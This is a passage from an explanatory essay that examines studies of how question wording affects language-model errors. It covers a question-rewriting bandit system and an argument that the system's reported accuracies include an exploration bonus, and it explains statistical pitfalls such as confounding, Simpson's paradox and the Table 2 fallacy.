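| Wrong assumptions per conversation | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Average length in turns | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Final accuracy | 63.5% | 59.8% |

Asking for the missing detail prevented most of the wrong assumptions but didn't improve the final answers. The user corrected wrong assumptions in both conditions, so the model got the detail either way, and asking mainly changed when it arrived. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a person accepts the first answer and ends the conversation.

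More than a third of the final answers were wrong even though the user had normally made the intended reading clear by then, so ambiguity can't easily explain those errors. GPT-5.4 may have lacked the information needed to answer, and Dutta and colleagues also found that models failed to use details stated plainly in the question, such as "as of 2017".

The number of wrong assumptions depends partly on the study's design. Each question appeared once for each of its readings, for a total of 3,649 conversations. A model that always chose the same reading of a question would match the user in 1,142 of them, or 31%. GPT-5.4 completed 32% of conversations without a wrong assumption or a needless question. Real users presumably want the most common reading more often than in this design, so they would encounter fewer wrong assumptions.

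### Taking details away

Wen and colleagues did the reverse, starting with complete queries and removing details. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the vaguer versions, and two of the researchers checked them. A judge then graded the answers to both versions against what the complete query asked for.

With all the important details removed, scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark. But the agents' claims did not measurably lose support in the documents they cited, as they should have if vagueness mainly led agents to make things up. The share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them went from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu, a small research model. Neither change was statistically significant.

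One query asked about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, as a treatment for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When Wen and colleagues removed the mention of the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood. The score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 because the answer was about the wrong patients.

The missing detail could also be a technical term. Another query named the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans*, and replacing the name with "a fungus" lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.25. A program that rewrites questions in plainer language could lower the score in the same way if it replaces a precise term with a general one.

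The citation results cover only claims that came with a citation, and many of those lacked support even when the query was complete. These agents could also search for evidence. A model that answers from memory has no documents to rely on, so a vague question might leave it more room to speculate, as Watson and colleagues suggest. But Su and Cardie's models answered from memory, and accepting answers to any reading of a question removed most of the gap, so speculation can explain little of it on short factual questions.

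## What do the weights of a question-rewriting system mean?

*QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a question-rewriting system that learns which kind of rewording to use for which question. Like the statistical model that Watson and colleagues fitted, the system attaches weights to a question's features, but its weights predict how well an answer will score after a particular kind of rewording. The system uses those predictions to choose a rewording. In February 2026, Cho and colleagues released an expanded version of the paper that added accuracy figures.

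### How QueryBandits works

QueryBandits is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that uses the features of each case to choose one of several actions and learns from the resulting reward. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler must divide coins between trying new machines and playing the best one so far. In QueryBandits, the cases are questions and the actions are five rewrite strategies, each a fixed instruction to a language model.

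| Strategy | What the instruction asks for |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | different words with the same meaning |
| Simplify | short, concrete phrasing without nested clauses |
| Disambiguate | explicit names and dates in place of unclear pronouns and time expressions |
| Expand | context that the question only implies, such as its scope, period or place |
| Clarify Terms | short definitions of technical terms, in brackets |

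The last three may insert a placeholder such as "[TIMEFRAME]" or "[ENTITY]" if a detail is missing, so that the rewriting model doesn't have to guess.

For each question, the system goes through five steps:

1. GPT-4o tags 17 features of the question as present or absent.
2. The algorithm, which receives the tags but not the text, picks a strategy.
3. A language model rewrites the question accordingly.
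4. GPT-4o answers the rewritten question.
5. The answer gets the same combined score from 0 to 1 that Watson and colleagues used, and the algorithm updates its weights.

In one example, GPT-4o counted eight whole numbers in a range that contained nine. After Expand lengthened the question, GPT-4o counted nine. The tags also changed, because the longer question had several subordinate clauses.

Cho and colleagues ran the system on about 1,050 questions from each of the 16 benchmark configurations. GPT-4o had answered all of these questions correctly in their original wording but incorrectly in some rewordings. Scoring requires a reference answer, so the system can learn only from questions with known answers.

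### From tags to a choice

Let $x$ be the list of 17 tags for a question, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Each strategy $k$ has its own list of 17 weights, $\theta_k$, and the predicted reward is

$$\hat r_k = x^\top\theta_k = x_1\theta_{k1} + x_2\theta_{k2} + \dots + x_{17}\theta_{k,17}.$$

This is just the sum of the weights of the features that are present. With five strategies there are 85 weights in all.

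Cho and colleagues tried several ways of learning them. One, LinUCB, keeps a 17-by-17 table $A_k$ and a list $b_k$ for each strategy. $A_k$ records how often the strategy has met each feature and each pair of features, and $b_k$ adds up the rewards it earned when each feature was present. At the start, $A_k = \lambda I$ and $b_k = 0$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a ridge penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero while there is little data. Each time the system uses strategy $k$ and receives a reward $r$, it updates them:

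$$A_k \leftarrow A_k + xx^\top, \qquad b_k \leftarrow b_k + r\,x, \qquad \hat\theta_k = A_k^{-1}b_k.$$

For the next question, it picks the strategy with the largest value of

$$x^\top\hat\theta_k + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_k^{-1}x}.$$

The first term is the predicted reward. The second is larger for a strategy that the system has rarely tried on similar questions, and $\alpha$ sets how much that counts. The algorithm therefore sometimes chooses a strategy because it has little data on that strategy.

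Thompson sampling gets the same effect by chance. It describes the weights of each strategy by a normal distribution with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, draws one set of weights $\tilde\theta_k$ from each distribution, and picks the strategy with the largest $x^\top\tilde\theta_k$. A strategy with little data has a wide distribution, so it will occasionally draw high weights and get a turn. After a reward $r$, the update is

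$$\Sigma_{\text{new}}^{-1} = \Sigma_k^{-1} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}xx^\top, \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \Sigma_{\text{new}}\left(\Sigma_k^{-1}\mu_k + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}r\,x\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the assumed variance of the noise in the rewards.

Both methods update only the strategy they used, because they never find out what the other four would have earned on that question.

### Predicting a bad score and choosing a strategy

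A feature can be very useful for predicting the reward and useless for choosing a strategy, or the other way round. Suppose there are only two strategies, with these invented weights:

| Feature | Simplify | Expand |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Domain specialisation | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Ambiguity | −0.16 | −0.16 |

For a question that is answerable but neither specialised nor ambiguous, the predicted rewards are 0.75 for Simplify and 0.70 for Expand, so the system picks Simplify. If the question is also specialised, the predictions become 0.70 for Simplify and 0.75 for Expand, so the system picks Expand. If it is ambiguous as well, both predictions fall by 0.16, to 0.54 and 0.59, and the system still picks Expand.

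The reason is that the choice depends only on the difference between the two predictions:

$$x^\top\theta_{\text{Expand}} - x^\top\theta_{\text{Simplify}} = \sum_j x_j\left(\theta_{\text{Expand},j} - \theta_{\text{Simplify},j}\right).$$

Ambiguity has the same weight under both strategies, so it cancels when the system compares them. The weights for specialisation average to zero across the two strategies. If the system used both equally often, a model that left out the strategy would therefore show no association between specialisation and reward. Watson and colleagues found almost no association between domain specificity and wrong answers, but domain specificity could still help in choosing a rewording.

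In the real data, ambiguity (Cho and colleagues' name for underspecification) behaves much as it does in the example. Cho and colleagues compared the average reward for questions with and without each feature, separately for each strategy. Ambiguous questions scored about 15 to 18 points lower (presumably on a scale of 100) whichever strategy the system used. Subjective questions scored 10 to 14 points lower, answerable questions about 17 points higher, and questions with a clear purpose 15 to 18 points higher. These features strongly predict which questions will go badly, but for choosing a strategy, all that matters is how much the gap varies between strategies, which for ambiguity is about 3 points. The comparison doesn't adjust for other features or for the benchmark.

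Cho and colleagues describe domain specialisation as highly predictive of the reward under Expand and only weakly predictive under Simplify, and suggest that specialised questions need the qualifiers that Expand adds. But a higher weight under Expand doesn't make Expand the better choice for these questions, because Expand did about 6 points worse than Simplify on average. If 81% of the questions are specialised, as in Watson and colleagues' data, and Expand beat Simplify by even 1 point on those, it would have to lose by nearly 40 points on the rest to end up 6 points behind. More likely, Expand is just less harmful on specialised questions than on others.

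### A model without a constant

The formulas in both versions of the paper use only the 17 tags, without the constant that regression models normally include. A question with no tags therefore has a predicted reward of zero under every strategy, and the weights of common features absorb the average reward.

Take a feature that is present in every one of 100 questions, with an average reward of 0.7 and a ridge penalty of 1. If it is the only feature, then $A = 1 + 100 = 101$ and $b = 100 \times 0.7 = 70$, so

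$$\hat\theta = \frac{70}{101} \approx 0.69.$$

Every question has the feature, so the data cannot show what it does, even though a weight of 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 looks like a large benefit. If a second feature is also present in every question, the two share the average reward and each gets a weight of about 0.35.

The same thing happens if the feature is present in only 50 of the 100 questions. If the average reward is 0.7 with or without it, its weight is 35/51, again about 0.69, because the model has no other way to predict a reward above zero.

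With 17 tags, the problem is milder for rare features because the common tags together act as a rough constant. But this makes the weights of the common tags very hard to interpret. The three most common tags in Watson and colleagues' collection are clear purpose, answerability and presupposition, and a large positive weight for any of them may mostly reflect the average reward.

The penalty also distorts the weights, because two strategies with the same average reward can get different weights if the system used one more than the other. With an average reward of 0.7, a strategy used 10 times gets a weight of 7/11, or 0.64, while one used 100 times gets 0.69.

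The differences of 15 to 18 points for ambiguity don't have this problem, because they compare average rewards directly.

### Learning from its own choices

Unlike most regressions, a bandit uses early rewards to choose what data to collect next, which can bias what it learns.

For example, a strategy might produce a right answer half the time, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The system tries it once, then drops it if it fails or tries it once more if it succeeds. The strategy's recorded average will be 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time, and 1 a quarter of the time. The expected average is therefore 0.375, although the true value is 0.5. It is too low because the system only collects more data after a success, so a second try can correct a lucky start but not an unlucky one.

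In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved that averages are systematically too low when data collection meets certain natural conditions. Their example is a clinical trial that assigns more patients to treatments that look promising early. On average, such a trial underestimates the effect of every treatment, including the best one.

The same thing can happen to a single weight. If Expand did badly on the first few ambiguous questions, the system would use it less on later ones, and the weight for ambiguity under Expand could stay too low.

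The usual measures of uncertainty can also fail. Standard confidence intervals rely on estimates following a normal distribution, but *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* (2025) points out that estimates from ordinary regression may not do so when earlier results influence later data. Researchers can normally use more robust standard errors when a linear model is wrong, but no equivalent result exists for this kind of data. The linear model in QueryBandits is surely wrong to some extent, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out combinations of features.

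Some methods correct for adaptive data collection, but according to *Statistical Limits of Adaptive Linear Models* (2023), those that work for any adaptive way of collecting data widen the error bound for a single weight by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. With 17 features, that is a factor of about 4.

Newer theory is more encouraging. *Statistical Inference under Adaptive Sampling with LinUCB* (2025) explains that, for simple bandits, average rewards behave normally in the long run if the rate at which the algorithm uses each action settles to a predictable value. *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025) calls this regularity stability and reports that recent work has established it for LinUCB. But these results apply to long runs, and QueryBandits had only about 1,050 questions per benchmark to divide among five strategies.

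This bias is probably one of the smaller problems with the weights. The versions that used features kept trying all five strategies and used even the most common one for only 25% to 30% of the questions, so they can't have dropped many strategies after a bad start.

### Explanations for individual weights

Cho and colleagues offer an explanation for the highest and lowest weight of each strategy:

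| Strategy | Does best with | Does worst with | Their reason for the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | answerability | presupposition | rewording can break the assumption |
| Simplify | pragmatic features | superlatives | simplifying removes the comparison |
| Disambiguate | complex clauses | polysemous words | the rewriter picks the wrong sense |
| Expand | contextual constraints | ambiguity | there is no detail to expand |
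| Clarify Terms | rare words | complex clauses | definitions make the sentence harder to parse |

These explanations are untested, and several could be reversed to explain the opposite result. If Expand had done best on ambiguous questions, the obvious explanation would have been that vague questions gain most from added detail. The claim about Disambiguate is also odd, since its instruction is about pronouns and time expressions and doesn't mention words with several senses. Expand may also have trouble with vague questions because it fills them with placeholders like "[LOCATION]", leaving GPT-4o to answer without the missing details. Reading a few hundred rewritten questions would show how often any of this happens.

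The table also doesn't show how large the differences between the weights are, because Cho and colleagues rescaled them so that the highest became 100% and the lowest 0%. If the highest weight were 0.051 and the lowest 0.050, the table would still list them as 100% and 0%.

Cho and colleagues don't claim that the weights are causal. The first version of their paper says of its associations that each coefficient "does not strictly prove a causal mechanism", and both versions list this as a limitation. The system deliberately changes a question's wording, but it does so by choosing a rewriting strategy. It never adds or removes one feature on its own to measure the effect, so a feature's weight still comes from comparing different questions.

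### Reported results and the 87.5% win rate

Published accuracy across the 16 benchmark configurations averaged 0.681 without rewriting and 0.766 with contextual Thompson sampling, a gain of 8.5 percentage points. Thompson sampling without the features averaged 0.722, and Cho and colleagues treat this lower score as evidence that the features carry useful information. Using Expand for every question lowered average accuracy to 0.619.

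The abstract instead reports an 87.5% win rate for contextual Thompson sampling. This is the share of questions whose answer scored strictly higher with rewriting than without it, not the share answered correctly. The score also rewards overlap with the reference, so "2010" scores higher than "Beyoncé took a break from music in 2010", although both are correct. A switch from the longer answer to the shorter one therefore counts as a win.

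Most of the wins must come from questions where the judge's verdict stayed the same and only fuzzy match or BLEU-1 improved. If GPT-4o got 68.1% of questions right without rewriting, then at most 31.9% could have gone from wrong to right, which leaves at least 55.6 points of the 87.5% win rate to the other questions. A high win rate also doesn't guarantee a higher reward. FTPL, an algorithm that ignores features, won 62.8% of its comparisons but earned a lower total reward than no rewriting (716 against 729).

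The abstract also says that the system outperforms Paraphrase by 42.6% and Expand by 60.3%. These figures are differences between win rates measured against no rewriting (87.5 minus 44.9, and 87.5 minus 27.2), not reductions in wrong answers.

### An accuracy that should be impossible

EXP3, another of the algorithms, also does not use the features. It raises the probability of strategies that have produced high rewards. Its published accuracy is 0.756, compared with 0.682 for the best fixed strategy.

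That shouldn't be possible. If an algorithm picks strategy $k$ with probability $p_k$, whatever the question, its expected accuracy is

$$\sum_k p_k a_k \le \max_k a_k,$$

where $a_k$ is the accuracy of always using strategy $k$. An even mix of strategies that score 0.68 and 0.62 will score 0.65 on average. No mix can beat its best ingredient.

Unlike a fixed strategy, EXP3 starts afresh on each benchmark and can learn to favour a different strategy each time, but this advantage adds very little. Picking the best fixed strategy for each benchmark with hindsight would give about 0.689, based on Cho and colleagues' published figures for each one. Luck can't explain the rest either, because over nearly 17,000 questions it should move the average by well under a point. The same anomaly appears in the win rates, where EXP3 won 86.5% of its comparisons but none of the five strategies it chose from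 won more than 50.1%.

Neither version of the paper explains this pattern. In the first, Cho and colleagues give no accuracy figures, but the total rewards they report already show it, with 797 for EXP3 and 732 for the best fixed strategy. In the second, they present the pattern as a finding and conclude that adapting over time helps even without features.

### The exploration bonus

There is a likely explanation in how Cho and colleagues measure reward. Their "exploration-adjusted reward" adds a bonus of $0.1H$ to the reward for each question, where

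$$H = -\frac{\sum_k p_k\log p_k}{\log 5}$$

and $p_k$ is now the share of questions so far on which the algorithm used strategy $k$. $H$ is 0 for an algorithm that always uses the same strategy and 1 for one that uses all five equally. The bonus is meant to credit algorithms for exploring, and it has nothing to do with whether an answer is right. The published accuracies look as if they include it.

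This can be checked with another published measure, regret, which is the best reward that any rewrite of the question would have earned minus the reward the algorithm actually earned. On the same questions, average reward plus average regret must therefore come to the same total for every algorithm. In the table below, the regrets are averages over the 16 configurations. (The summary row in the paper doesn't quite match its own entries, but using it gives much the same picture.)

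| | Published accuracy | Average regret | Sum | Excess over 0.825 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0.681 | 0.144 | 0.825 | 0.000 |
| Always Clarify Terms | 0.658 | 0.168 | 0.826 | 0.001 |
| Always Expand | 0.619 | 0.207 | 0.826 | 0.001 |
| Thompson sampling without features | 0.722 | 0.147 | 0.869 | 0.044 |
| EXP3 | 0.756 | 0.163 | 0.919 | 0.094 |
| Thompson sampling with features | 0.766 | 0.153 | 0.919 | 0.094 |

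For the fixed policies, which earn no bonus, the sums are the same to within rounding, which suggests that the "accuracy" is an average reward. For the learning algorithms, the sums are too high by an amount consistent with the bonus. The excess is just under 0.1 for the two that spread their choices widely, and less than half that for Thompson sampling without features, which tended to settle on one strategy.

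The match holds for each benchmark separately. In each of the 16 configurations, the sum for the best-scoring algorithm exceeds the sum for no rewriting by 0.086 to 0.099, which is within the bonus's maximum of 0.1. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the sum for contextual Thompson sampling is 1.01, although no reward can be higher than 1.

Cho and colleagues noticed that their contextual algorithms have higher regret than no rewriting. They attribute this to early exploration, which they say leads to higher final accuracy. That could be true if the accuracies came only from the end of each run. But then it would be a remarkable coincidence that the gap almost exactly equals the bonus in all 16 cases, and EXP3's result would still be impossible.

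So the accuracy figures almost certainly include the bonus, though only rescoring the original answers could confirm or rule this out. Without the bonus, contextual Thompson sampling would score about 0.672, slightly worse than the 0.681 for leaving the questions unchanged. Thompson sampling without features would score about 0.678, so the apparent benefit of the features would disappear too. EXP3 would score about 0.662, almost the same as picking one of the five strategies at random (0.660). A bonus of nearly 0.1 would also turn ties and narrow losses into wins, which would explain how EXP3 reached a win rate of 86.5%.

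The results for fixed strategies aren't affected. Paraphrase and Simplify made almost no difference on average, and the other three strategies made things worse.

The system's performance is the best available test of whether the weights can guide a choice. With the bonus removed, a system that used them did about 1 point better than random choice and about 1 point worse than always using the best fixed strategy. Some of that shortfall came from exploring while it learned. A longer run might do better, since picking the best rewrite for each question with hindsight would give 0.825. But much of that figure could be luck, because GPT-4o's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If five independent attempts were each right 68% of the time, at least one would be right for 99.7% of questions, even if all five used the same wording.

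## Why can a weight be large, or change sign, without a cause?

In the weights that Watson and colleagues published, longer questions and requests for an opinion both go with fewer wrong answers. That is a poor reason to pad every question or to ask a model for opinions instead of facts, because the weights may describe the data accurately and still predict poorly what happens when somebody changes the wording.

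### Jargon and obscure facts

Suppose a model gets 60% of questions about obscure facts wrong and 20% of questions about familiar ones, whatever the wording. Technical terms appear in 80% of the obscure questions and 20% of the familiar ones. With 500 questions of each kind, the results are:

| | Obscure | Familiar | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With jargon | 400 | 100 | 240 + 20 = 260 | 52% |
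| Without jargon | 100 | 400 | 60 + 80 = 140 | 28% |

The odds ratio for jargon is about 2.8, which corresponds to a weight of 1.02. This is larger than the largest risk-raising weight in the real table, which is 0.868 for lack of specificity. But replacing every technical term with plain English would not change the error rate, because wording has no effect in this example. Obscurity is a confounder that causes both the jargon and the errors.

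Obscure facts raise the error rate by 40 percentage points, and they are 60 points more common among questions with jargon (80% against 20%). The 24-point gap is the product of these two differences. A confounder that is only weakly related to either the feature or the errors can't produce a gap this large.

Adding obscurity to the statistical model would bring the weight for jargon to zero only if researchers could measure obscurity well. If a tag for obscurity were right 80% of the time, the odds ratio for jargon would still be about 2.0 among questions tagged as obscure and 2.3 among the others. None of the features in the real data records how widely known a fact is.

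Confounding can also hide an effect. Suppose the mix of questions is the same, but jargon helps the model, cutting its error rate from 60% to 32% on obscure facts and from 20% to 12% on familiar ones. Questions with jargon now get 128 + 12 = 140 wrong answers out of 500. That is 28%, the same as for questions without jargon, so the weight is zero even though jargon prevents more than 40% of the errors that would otherwise occur on those questions. Jargon could therefore still affect errors even though the weight for domain specificity is only 0.003.

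*Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* discusses a medical example of this kind. Half of the patients died in both the treated and untreated groups, and an association between treatment and death appears only when the analysis includes the patients' sex.

### Why longer questions look safer

Length has a weight of −0.212 and a rank correlation with risk of −0.274, one of the strongest in the table. Yet within the abstractive format, where the model gets no passage or options, longer questions are Risky more often. Both can be true at once. Suppose there are 1,000 extractive questions and 1,000 abstractive ones:

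| | Long questions | Risky | Short questions | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 900 | 72 (8%) | 100 | 8 (8%) |
| Abstractive | 100 | 60 (60%) | 900 | 360 (40%) |
| Together | 1,000 | 132 (13.2%) | 1,000 | 368 (36.8%) |

Question length is unrelated to risk in one format, and longer questions are riskier in the other. But pooling the formats makes short questions look almost three times as risky as long ones, because 90% of the long questions come with a passage. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

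The same pattern in the real data has a likely explanation. Watson and colleagues define length as the number of tokens in the question and any context. An extractive question comes with a Wikipedia passage, so it counts as much longer than the same question asked alone. Length therefore largely indicates whether the model had the passage. The fit that produced the −0.212 has no term for format, so the weight on length probably reflects the effect of the passage.

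The separate figures aren't always more trustworthy than the pooled ones. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, simulated the birth weight, adult weight and blood pressure of 1,000 men. High blood pressure was less common among men with a low birth weight (27.2%) than among the others (36.2%). But when they split the men by adult weight, it was slightly more common among those with a low birth weight in both groups: 23.1% against 19.9% among the lighter men, and 56.9% against 55.0% among the heavier ones.

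There is a good argument against splitting the men by adult weight. Birth weight may affect a man's blood pressure partly through his adult weight, and comparing only men of similar adult weight would remove that part of the effect. Format is different, because rewording a question doesn't give the model a passage or take one away. Someone who wants to know what happens when they lengthen a question should therefore compare questions of the same format.

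Choosing the right comparison depends on knowing what affects what. The figures alone can't show which one to use, because the arithmetic is the same in both examples. Arah (2008) makes this point in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, a response to Tu and colleagues that warns against using statistical criteria to decide what to adjust for.

Even within the abstractive format, the rise in risk may come partly from pooling six benchmarks. Longer questions could be riskier because more of them come from HotpotQA, one of the riskiest benchmarks.

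### What does it mean to hold the other features fixed?

A weight compares questions that differ in one feature and are alike in all the others in the model. When features overlap, few questions fit that description, and those that do may be unusual. For five of the features, the weight has the opposite sign to the simple correlation with risk. Two of these, parse tree height and domain specificity, have weights very close to zero (0.011 and 0.003). The other three are:

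| Feature | Simple correlation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Query-scenario mismatch | 0.153 | −0.064 |
| Subjectivity | 0.044 | −0.168 |
| Contextual constraints | −0.081 | 0.044 |

Tu and colleagues give the formula behind such reversals for an ordinary linear regression with two features. If $r_{y1}$ and $r_{y2}$ are the correlations of the features with the outcome, and $r_{12}$ is their correlation with each other, the standardised weight of the first feature is

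$$\beta_1 = \frac{r_{y1} - r_{12}\,r_{y2}}{1 - r_{12}^2}.$$

The numerator subtracts whatever the first feature owes to its overlap with the second. Query-scenario mismatch, a request that doesn't fit the task format, has a correlation of 0.153 with risk. Lack of specificity has a correlation of 0.271 with risk and 0.38 with mismatch. Putting these into the formula gives

$$\beta_1 = \frac{0.153 - 0.38 \times 0.271}{1 - 0.38^2} \approx 0.058.$$

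So adjusting for one other feature removes more than half of the association. It would turn negative if the two features had a correlation above about 0.56. The real model adjusts for 19 more features, and overlap with some of those could easily push the weight below zero. (The real model is also ordinal and not linear, so this is only a rough guide.)

A published example shows why the mismatch and lack-of-specificity features overlap. The tagger marked "What type of forested areas can be found on the highest terrace?" as a mismatch because it gives no location or context. The tag for lack of specificity is also meant to record missing details like these. Comparing this question only with equally vague ones therefore removes the difference that led the tagger to mark it as a mismatch.

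Subjectivity also overlaps with answerability. Under the tagger's instructions, a question that asks for an opinion isn't answerable, so most subjective questions should lose that tag. The subjectivity weight of −0.168 therefore mainly reflects how requests for an opinion differ from other questions with no checkable answer, such as forecasts. Turning a factual question into a request for an opinion would usually change both tags. The question's score would rise by 1.106 for the loss of answerability and fall by 0.168 for subjectivity. The net rise of 0.938 multiplies the odds of a worse outcome by about 2.6, even though the negative weight makes subjectivity look protective.

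Adding the year to a vague question usually changes two features. It adds a contextual constraint, which raises the score slightly, by 0.044, and it makes the question specific, which lowers the score by 0.868. Together the changes lower the score by 0.824, which cuts the odds of a wrong answer by more than half. In this model, the advice to add a time or place depends entirely on the weight for lack of specificity, so it is only as reliable as the causal interpretation of that weight.

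Adjusting for other features can't explain every conflict between weights. Clause complexity has a positive weight (0.568) and the number of clauses a negative one (−0.262), but their simple correlations with risk also have opposite signs (0.155 and −0.272). The number of clauses has almost the same correlation with risk as length does. If the parser counted clauses in the passage as well as in the question, both measures would mostly reflect whether there was a passage. The paper doesn't specify which text the parser read.

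Removing a question's nested clauses would lower the score by 0.568, but it would also reduce the number of clauses, the length and the depth of the grammar, which all have negative weights. If each fell by one unit on the paper's rescaled measures, the score would rise by 0.262 + 0.212 + 0.128 = 0.602, and the paper's model would predict no benefit from simplifying. One unit is presumably a standard deviation, which is more than most edits would change, so the real offset is probably smaller. Still, the weight for clause complexity alone can't show what simplifying a question would do, even within the paper's model.

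### One regression can't measure every effect

Reading a whole table of weights as a list of effects is a deeper problem. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) named it after the table where it usually appears. The first table in a medical paper typically describes the patients, and the second lists adjusted estimates for every variable in one model.

Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke. Older people and smokers have more strokes, and Westreich and Greenland suppose that they are also more likely to become infected, so the researchers adjust for age and smoking:

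$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{HIV} + \beta_2\,\text{smoking} + \beta_3\,\text{age},$$

where $p$ is the chance of a stroke. If age and smoking are the only confounders, $\beta_1$ gives the total effect of HIV. But $\beta_2$ doesn't give the total effect of smoking. The model compares smokers and non-smokers who have the same HIV status, which leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making infection more likely. Epidemiologists call what remains a direct effect. It can be smaller than the total effect, larger, or of the opposite sign.

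The features of a question can also affect one another. Changing "When did Neil Armstrong land on the moon?" to "When did he land on the moon?" adds anaphora, a pronoun with nothing to refer back to. The new question also lacks specificity and may no longer be answerable. The weight for anaphora is 0.214, an odds ratio of 1.24, which leaves out the other two changes. Including lack of specificity raises the odds ratio to about 3, and losing the answerability tag as well raises it to about 9. So even if all three weights were free of confounding, the anaphora weight alone would greatly understate the harm of using the pronoun.

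A single regression can also give a valid estimate for one variable but not for the others. Westreich and Greenland add an unmeasured factor that makes both smoking and stroke more likely. The estimate for HIV is still valid, because adjusting for smoking blocks the only link between HIV and the unmeasured factor. But the estimate for smoking is now confounded, and the estimate for age is biased too, even though the unmeasured factor is unrelated to age.

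The estimate for age is biased because smoking is a collider, a variable with two separate causes, here age and the unmeasured factor. Among people who smoke the same amount, those whose age makes smoking less likely must on average have more of the unmeasured factor. Adjusting for smoking therefore creates a correlation between age and the unmeasured factor, which were unrelated before.

Answerability may be a collider in the question data, since the tagger may withhold the tag either because a question is vague or because it doesn't know the answer. Suppose that vagueness has no effect on errors, and that 1,000 questions divide equally between clear and vague and, within each group, between familiar and obscure facts. The error rates are again 20% and 60%. The tagger marks a question as answerable only if it is clear and the fact is familiar. That leaves 750 questions without the tag:

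| Not tagged as answerable | Familiar | Obscure | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 250 | 60% |
| Vague | 250 | 250 | 40% |

Vague questions now appear less likely than clear ones to get wrong answers, with an odds ratio of 0.44, because a clear question ends up in this group only if its fact is obscure. If something like this happened in the real data, adjusting for answerability made the weight for lack of specificity too small, which understates the effect of wording.

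DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a short guide based on lecture notes, concludes that researchers can usually interpret at most one weight in a regression as a total causal effect. Measuring several effects takes several regressions, each with its own set of adjustment variables. A primer for stroke researchers, *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, goes further and says the weights of the adjustment variables aren't worth reporting.

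That advice is for studies of one cause, and applying it in full to Watson and colleagues would be unfair, because they set out to map associations and say so. A table of 21 weights is a good description of how a model makes its predictions. It becomes misleading when a reader takes "protective" to mean that adding the feature to a question would make a wrong answer less likely.

### Odds ratios can change without confounding

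Researchers often check for confounding by adding a variable to a model and seeing whether the other weights change. This check can mislead with odds ratios, because they can change even when there is no confounding.

Suppose a feature triples the odds of a wrong answer and is equally common in easy and hard questions. It raises the error rate from 10% to 25% on easy questions and from 50% to 75% on hard ones. If half of the questions are easy, the overall error rate rises from 30% to 50%, which is an odds ratio of only 2.3. Adding difficulty to the model would therefore raise the feature's weight from 0.85 to 1.10, even though difficulty is not a confounder here.

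The discrepancy is small when the outcome is rare, which is why Westreich and Greenland assume a rare outcome. Risky questions aren't rare, at 31% of the collection, so some of the change in weights after adding terms for dataset and format may just reflect how odds ratios behave. Differences in the error rate itself don't have this problem. In the example, the feature adds 15 points on easy questions and 25 on hard ones, and the overall difference is their average, 20.

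### Choosing questions by their answers

Associations can also come from how researchers choose their questions. For QueryBandits, the question-rewriting system, Cho and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-4o answered it correctly in its original wording and got between one and three of five rewordings wrong.

Cho and colleagues did this because rewriting rarely improved accuracy in early runs on unmodified benchmark questions. When the algorithms could leave a question alone, they usually ended up doing so. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o had memorised the original wording. The two conditions gave them questions on which a rewrite could make a difference, but also changed which associations could appear in the data.

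To see how this can hide an association, suppose there are 1,000 questions about famous subjects and 1,000 about obscure ones. GPT-4o always gets some of them right, never gets others right, and gets the rest right 60% of the time:

| | Always right | Sometimes right | Never right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous subjects | 700 | 200 | 100 | 82% |
| Obscure subjects | 200 | 200 | 600 | 32% |

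Questions that GPT-4o always gets right fail the second condition, and those it never gets right fail the first. This leaves only the middle column, where accuracy is 60% for both kinds of subject, so the 50-point difference between them disappears.

Filtering can also create an association. Suppose that GPT-4o has memorised the exact wording of 1,000 questions but not of another 1,000, and that half of each group concern obscure facts. It always answers the memorised questions correctly in their original wording. On the other questions and on all rewordings, it gets 80% of familiar facts right and 20% of obscure ones. Memorisation therefore doesn't affect accuracy on the rewordings, which is 50% in both groups.

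If we now keep only the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in their original wording, all 1,000 memorised questions stay, and accuracy on their rewordings is still 50%. Of the others, 400 about familiar facts and 100 about obscure ones stay, and accuracy on their rewordings is 68%. The first condition alone produces this 18-point gap. Any feature that is more common in memorised questions, perhaps because it is typical of a popular benchmark, would account for part of the gap and look harmful.

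The wording may not matter even for the questions that remain, because GPT-4o's answers vary between attempts. A question that it gets right 80% of the time in any wording has a 53% chance of meeting both conditions by luck.

In the QueryBandits data, ambiguous questions scored 15 to 18 points lower than others. This association remained after filtering, but the filtered data include only questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently, so the difference across all questions could be larger or smaller. Watson and colleagues kept both Safe and Risky questions, so their weights don't have this particular problem.

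### Do stable signs rule these explanations out?

The main associations kept their signs when Watson and colleagues left out one dataset at a time, which is the best reply to these doubts. An association due to chance or to one small benchmark would be unlikely to do that. Differences in average risk between benchmarks can't easily explain the signs either, if the refits included terms for dataset and format, as they seem to have done.

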